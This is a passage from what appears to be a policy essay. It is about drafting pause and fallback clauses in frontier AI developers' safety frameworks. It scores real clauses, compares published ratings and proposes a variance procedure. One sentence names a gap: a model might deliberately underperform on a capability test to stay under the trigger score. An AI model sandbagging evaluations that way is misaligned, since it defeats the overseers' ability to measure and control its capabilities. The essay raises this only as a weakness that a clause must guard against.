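> 2. An outside assessor, whom we cannot dismiss during a fixed term, will test each model every three months during training and again before release. If the assessor cannot complete a test on time, we will treat the model as having scored 60 percent.
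> 3. If the assessor finds that a model's weights should meet S and do not, paragraphs 4 and 5 take effect 24 hours later, without any further decision by us.
> 4. We will stop training that model, and any model at least as capable, until the assessor confirms that the weights meet S.
> 5. We will add protections we were not already using. If the weights still do not meet S after 60 days, we will withdraw the model from all use, including our own, until they do.
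> 6. We will publish the finding and our response within two days, on the same page as this policy. We will also publish the assessor's reasons for ending the pause.
> 7. An amendment that weakens this clause takes effect 90 days after we publish it with our reasons, and does not affect earlier findings. The assessor decides whether an amendment weakens the clause.

Some gaps remain. The developer still chooses T and S, and could start with an easy test or a low standard. A model might score 59 by deliberately underperforming. The assessor may want the developer to renew its contract, which would give it a reason to be lenient. The clause makes a breach much easier to see, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to enforce it.

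### Three real clauses

The table applies the nine tests to the interim-measures step in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's rule for Critical models, and Anthropic's current promise to delay when it is in the lead.

| Test | Anthropic 2.2, interim measures | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic 3.4, in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | Partly: doubt counts, but there is no fixed score | Partly: tests have preset scores, but staff make a "holistic judgment" | No: depends on rivals' secret work |
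| Finding by someone other than the product team | Partly: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: Safety Advisory Group, under the chief executive | Partly: same two officers as in 2.2 |
| Starts without a new decision | No: officers "may approve" measures | Partly: "halt" is firm, but the group only recommends | Partly: "will delay", but only "as needed" |
| Adds to what the company already does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
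| Costs more than the safeguard | No: measures are "faster or simpler" | Partly: depends on how long the halt lasts | Yes, probably |
| Stated end condition | Yes: full safeguards in place | Partly: could end once OpenAI has written a standard | Partly: also ends if the lead disappears |
| Time limit on interim measures | No | Not needed: allows none | Not needed: allows none |
| Public notice | Partly: board, trust and US government hear first | No: covers major deployments, not halts | Partly: within 30 days for some internal models |
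| Delay before amendments | No | No | No |

The first column is a little unfair to version 2.2 as a whole because it scores only the interim measures. Version 2.2's separate pause in training started at once and allowed no substitute, so it would score much better.

If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, and tests that a clause does not need are left out, the three clauses score 39, 44 and 50 percent. The promise to delay when in the lead scores highest, although it is probably the least likely of the three to take effect. Adding up the scores hides the fact that a clause is worth very little if nobody can observe its trigger, even if it passes every other test.

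### What published ratings measure

Published ratings cover whole frameworks, and most of their criteria concern other matters, such as how a company identifies risks. Alaga and colleagues proposed seven criteria with 21 more specific indicators. Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. The criteria include how likely the policy is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, how hard it is to follow, and whether third parties examine it. The rubric's authors suggest three ways to apply it:

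- A survey asks independent experts for grades and averages them.
- A Delphi study also gathers the experts in a workshop, after which they can revise their grades.
- An audit gives the graders access to confidential information.

The paper grades no real framework and contains no sample commitments, so it gives a drafter nothing to copy. But it keeps the grades for ambition and feasibility separate, so a low feasibility grade is visible even when the ambition grade is high.

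Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two other researchers checked the scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. One criterion was whether the company would pause development if it could not meet its own safeguard threshold. Four companies scored 50 percent on it, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

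The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. Staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, but it left the grading to the panel.

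| Company | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Score for putting development on hold | Grade for safety framework, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | C |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | D |

A single score, like those in the third column, gives little information about a fallback. OpenAI's framework has a rule to "halt further development", while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", yet both scored 50 percent. One reason is that the scale has no steps between 25 and 50, or between 50 and 75. The researchers also acknowledge that the study measures whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed. A company could therefore score well with a threshold that is far too high.

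The two ratings also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy. The SaferAI researchers scored version 2.2, while the panel graded Anthropic after it had dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic still received the panel's best grade for a framework, though the index recommends that it reverse the change. The index says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. It also recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Those are failures of the second and third tests above.

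Proposals for a joint pause had similar gaps. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that these proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. No company had offered to pause first.

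The ratings also suggest that a tighter clause is feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Several parts of the rewritten clause have already appeared in companies' policies. Naver has the testing schedule, the Emirati company G42 promises annual outside audits of its compliance, and Anthropic's version 2.2 had the pause in training. This evidence is limited because companies further from the frontier may find it easy to promise things they do not expect to have to do.

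### The case for looser drafting

A precise clause can hold a developer to a threshold that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the April revision had counted as a weakening, the rewritten clause would have delayed it until 1 July, a week before Anthropic replaced it. For those three months, the company would have had to follow a threshold that it already thought was mistaken.

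Fixed tests go out of date too. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical. Test T has the same problem, and so does the three-month schedule, which Anthropic also dropped in 2024. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low. That is reasonable if someone independent judges the argument, but if the company judges it, requiring a "strong" argument is not much better than requiring an "adequate" one.

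A strict rule can even prevent a safety improvement. Suppose a model has reached the trigger and its developer wants to retrain it to refuse dangerous requests more often. Paragraph 4 forbids this until the weights meet S, because retraining counts as training.

Harsh terms may also discourage companies from promising anything. Alaga and colleagues warned in 2024 about developers that rely on a commitment and then find they cannot carry it out, and Anthropic explained its rewrite in similar terms two years later. A company that foresees this problem may prefer to make no commitment, especially where the law would penalise it for breaking its own published rules. It is hard to know how many companies would do this. Six that had signed the Seoul commitments had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study, even though they were free to make its terms as soft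 as they liked. Soft terms therefore do not guarantee participation, though harsher terms would hardly have persuaded these six.

### A variance procedure

Regulators often deal with rules that fit a particular case badly by granting a variance, which is permission to depart from a rule under stated conditions. The rewritten clause could include one:

> 8. An outside panel may let us depart from one paragraph of this clause for up to 60 days if we show that an alternative protects people at least as well. The panel will decide within 14 days and publish its reasons before the departure begins. Until then, the clause applies in full. Cost and competition are not grounds for a departure.

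A developer that wants to retrain its model could apply under this paragraph, and would have a good case if it did the work on an isolated network. A developer whose test is obsolete could propose a better one. In both cases, outsiders would learn what the developer wanted to change and why the panel agreed.

The panel should be separate from the assessor, so that nobody reviews their own finding. Anthropic already has suitable rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. These reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

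The main drawback is delay. In the example, a developer that applies for a variance while its training is paused loses $14 million if the panel takes the full two weeks. Under Anthropic's timetable for outside reviews, the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board does and then has 30 days to comment, so a pause that lasted throughout would cost $37 million, almost as much as S. To decide within 14 days, the panel would need members on call who already had access to the developer's systems. In an emergency, one member could grant a 72-hour variance while the others considered the application.

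A developer can avoid most of the delay by applying early. If it notices in March that test T is obsolete, and expects its next model to reach the trigger in June, it can have an answer before any training has to stop. The wait is most disruptive when nobody foresaw the problem, and some unforeseen problems will be genuine.

Variances can also become routine, as exceptions to the American noise rule did after "feasible" came to mean "cheaper". The 60-day limit and published reasons make this less likely. The clause could also require the developer to propose an amendment if it needs a second variance from the same paragraph, since a rule that repeatedly needs exceptions is probably a bad rule.

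The ban on citing competition is the most debatable part. It would require a developer with a careless rival close behind to keep its pause or wait 90 days for an amendment. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasons for its 2026 rewrite will think that too strict. A developer that finds it too strict could add a release clause that sets a separate standard of evidence. Readers could then judge the exception in advance, which they could not do if a panel created it under pressure during a race.
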